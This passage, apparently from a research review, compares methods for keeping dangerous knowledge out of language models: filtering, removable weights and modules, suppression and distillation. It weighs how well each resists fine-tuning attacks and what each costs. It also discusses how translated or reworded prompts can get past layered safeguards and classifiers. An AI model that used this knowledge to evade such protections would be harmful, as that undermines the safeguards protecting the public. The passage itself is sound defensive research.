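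O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little by finding a dangerous document through a search tool, because a person could use the same tool. This is reasonable for a fact stated in one abstract, but their test didn't measure whether a model could combine many papers into a workable plan, which is where it might help an attacker most. They also see a use for this weakness in hosted models, since the developer could give only trusted researchers access to a restricted library.

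### Filtering single tokens

Removing a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph also discards the useful text around it. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related field.

They first labelled a sample of text with the features of a sparse autoencoder, marking a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They extended the labels to neighbouring tokens to treat phrases like "insert the catheter" as a unit. They then trained a small classifier on the sample. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to an infection or to malicious software. During pretraining, the model either receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them, or receives a placeholder instead.

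The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their performance dropped slightly in biology and showed no clear drop in other subjects.

It was also easier to train these models to refuse medical questions, perhaps because refusing only requires them to detect unfamiliar material. But they were poor at telling one removed subject from another. A developer who wanted a model to refuse questions about virology but discuss neurology would have trouble if the filter had removed both.

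### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach lets the model learn the material but keeps it in a part of the network that the developer can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved one attention head and 64 MLP units in each layer for biology, then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights. The researchers switched those weights off for articles confidently labelled as something else, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

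Confining knowledge to reserved weights and then deleting them can compensate for a filter's mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, tried to confine Spanish to the reserved weights, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted those weights, the model retained about as much from the unlabelled text as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates them too.

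However, the unlabelled stories were chosen at random, so they resembled the labelled ones. A real filter is more likely to miss passages with unusual wording, and these may not activate the reserved weights. The Wikipedia experiment is a better test because its labels came from a real classifier. There, the method still removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same performance on other topics.

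In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each dangerous field its own small module next to the main MLP. The developer can then switch modules on or off for different users, so a virologist could have the virology module without the nuclear physics one. They tested virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. One training run produced a model that could replace five separately filtered ones, and switching on several modules together caused no noticeable loss in performance.

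This eases the conflict between coverage and damage, because a broad removal no longer has to apply to everyone. But if ordinary medicine requires some virology, the main network will learn part of that knowledge. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may then be impossible with any method. A developer would also have to delete the modules before releasing the weights.

### Suppressing a topic throughout pretraining

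Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with unlearning in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them for gradient ascent, taking one ascent step after every 50 ordinary training steps. Gradient ascent tends to harm a finished model, but here continued training could repair the damage.

They also measured the harm to biology. In their 1-billion-parameter models, filtering alone raised the loss on correct medical answers by 1.27 and on biology answers by 0.44, a ratio of about three. With suppression, the increases were 4.09 and 0.59, a ratio of about seven. Suppression was less selective in the smallest model, where biology loss rose by 1.01. Even with the 1-billion-parameter models, biology students would be worse off than with filtering alone.

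### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

The methods so far require a developer to plan the removal before or during pretraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) start with a finished model. They first tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned something is enough to remove the knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs almost exactly. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new, randomly initialised network trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

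The two students behaved almost identically before the fine-tuning, so testing their answers could not have shown which one still had a head start in Korean. A developer can apply this result by making a model unlearn a topic and then training a fresh model on the first model's outputs.

Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that only partly resets the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

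N is random noise, and β sets its scale. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the network starts from scratch. The damaged network then learns to reproduce the outputs of the unlearned network. A larger α made relearning slower, but repairing the damage took more training.

The results were weaker on WMDP, a realistic task. The partial reset slowed relearning in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

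Distillation could also pass on the gaps in a removal that works only for some wordings. If the unlearned model still answers in native-script Hindi and the distillation text includes native-script Hindi, the student may learn the answers. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that distillation worked less well when the initial unlearning was poorer.

### Robustness and cost compared

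| Method | Largest model | Resistance to fine-tuning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | Still resistant after 305 million tokens | Under 1% more compute, and up to 9% of documents lost |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | 13 times as many tokens as RMU | A small classifier run over the training data |
| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 92 million tokens, against 13 million for RMU | 5% to 6% more compute |
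| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | Similar to filtering, in attacks with 0.5 million tokens | One training run, with slightly more parameters |
| Suppression during pretraining (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million for filtering | One extra training step in every 50, plus filtering |
| Distillation (Lee and colleagues) | 2 billion | Similar to filtering in small language and arithmetic models | 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining |

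The rows aren't directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on 305 million tokens. One likely reason is that the studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one did, and a model can get better at that by learning how such papers are written, before it has learned much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions about the content. The studies also differed in model size and subject.

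Within each study, methods that act during pretraining beat unlearning applied afterwards, usually by a wide margin. Suppression during pretraining has the largest advantage over filtering, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's training data. Document filtering has the best evidence at a realistic size. If a developer can't label the data reliably or needs to serve trusted specialists, removable modules look more promising. With half the labels missing, the modular model performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model performed as well as one 85% of the way through.

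### Unlearning as one layer among several

Rathi and Radford, citing documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, report that most frontier laboratories now use some basic filtering as a safety measure. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much protection the filtering provides.

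Laboratories and official evaluators have done some of this research themselves. Anthropic staff helped write the papers on token filtering and removable weights, and several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, helped write *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* and the token-filtering paper both recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. Roland and colleagues warn that removable modules would add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid, and they don't know how later training, such as instruction tuning, would affect the separation.

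The case for adding unlearning is strongest for hosted models. Users can't fine-tune them unless the developer offers that service. Circuit breaking also helps where filtering is weak, when the prompt contains worked examples or documents. A developer can apply it after training, in response to a newly discovered danger. Removal may also help other safeguards. Rathi and Radford expect that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at greater length about a dangerous task, giving a monitor more text to inspect.

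There are good reasons not to rely on unlearning even there. A customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless text could undo it by accident, and the same method can work on one model and fail on another. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, gave models a combined score for forgetting and general knowledge. RMU raised Mistral's score from 0.28 to 0.40 but left Llama's at 0.29 and Qwen's at 0.30. Their own version improved the scores of three of the four models they tested, but Llama scored zero, almost certainly because its general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

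Several layers of safeguards also protect less than they seem to if they all depend on the same words. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of dangerous questions and an unlearned model still answers 10% of them. If the failures are independent, 1% of the questions get answered, but if both layers fail on the same translated questions, 10% do. A developer should therefore test the layers together, with the same rewordings, translations and documents. If the weights are released, the tests also need to include fine-tuning attacks, and the evidence favours keeping the dangerous material out of pretraining over trying to remove it later.
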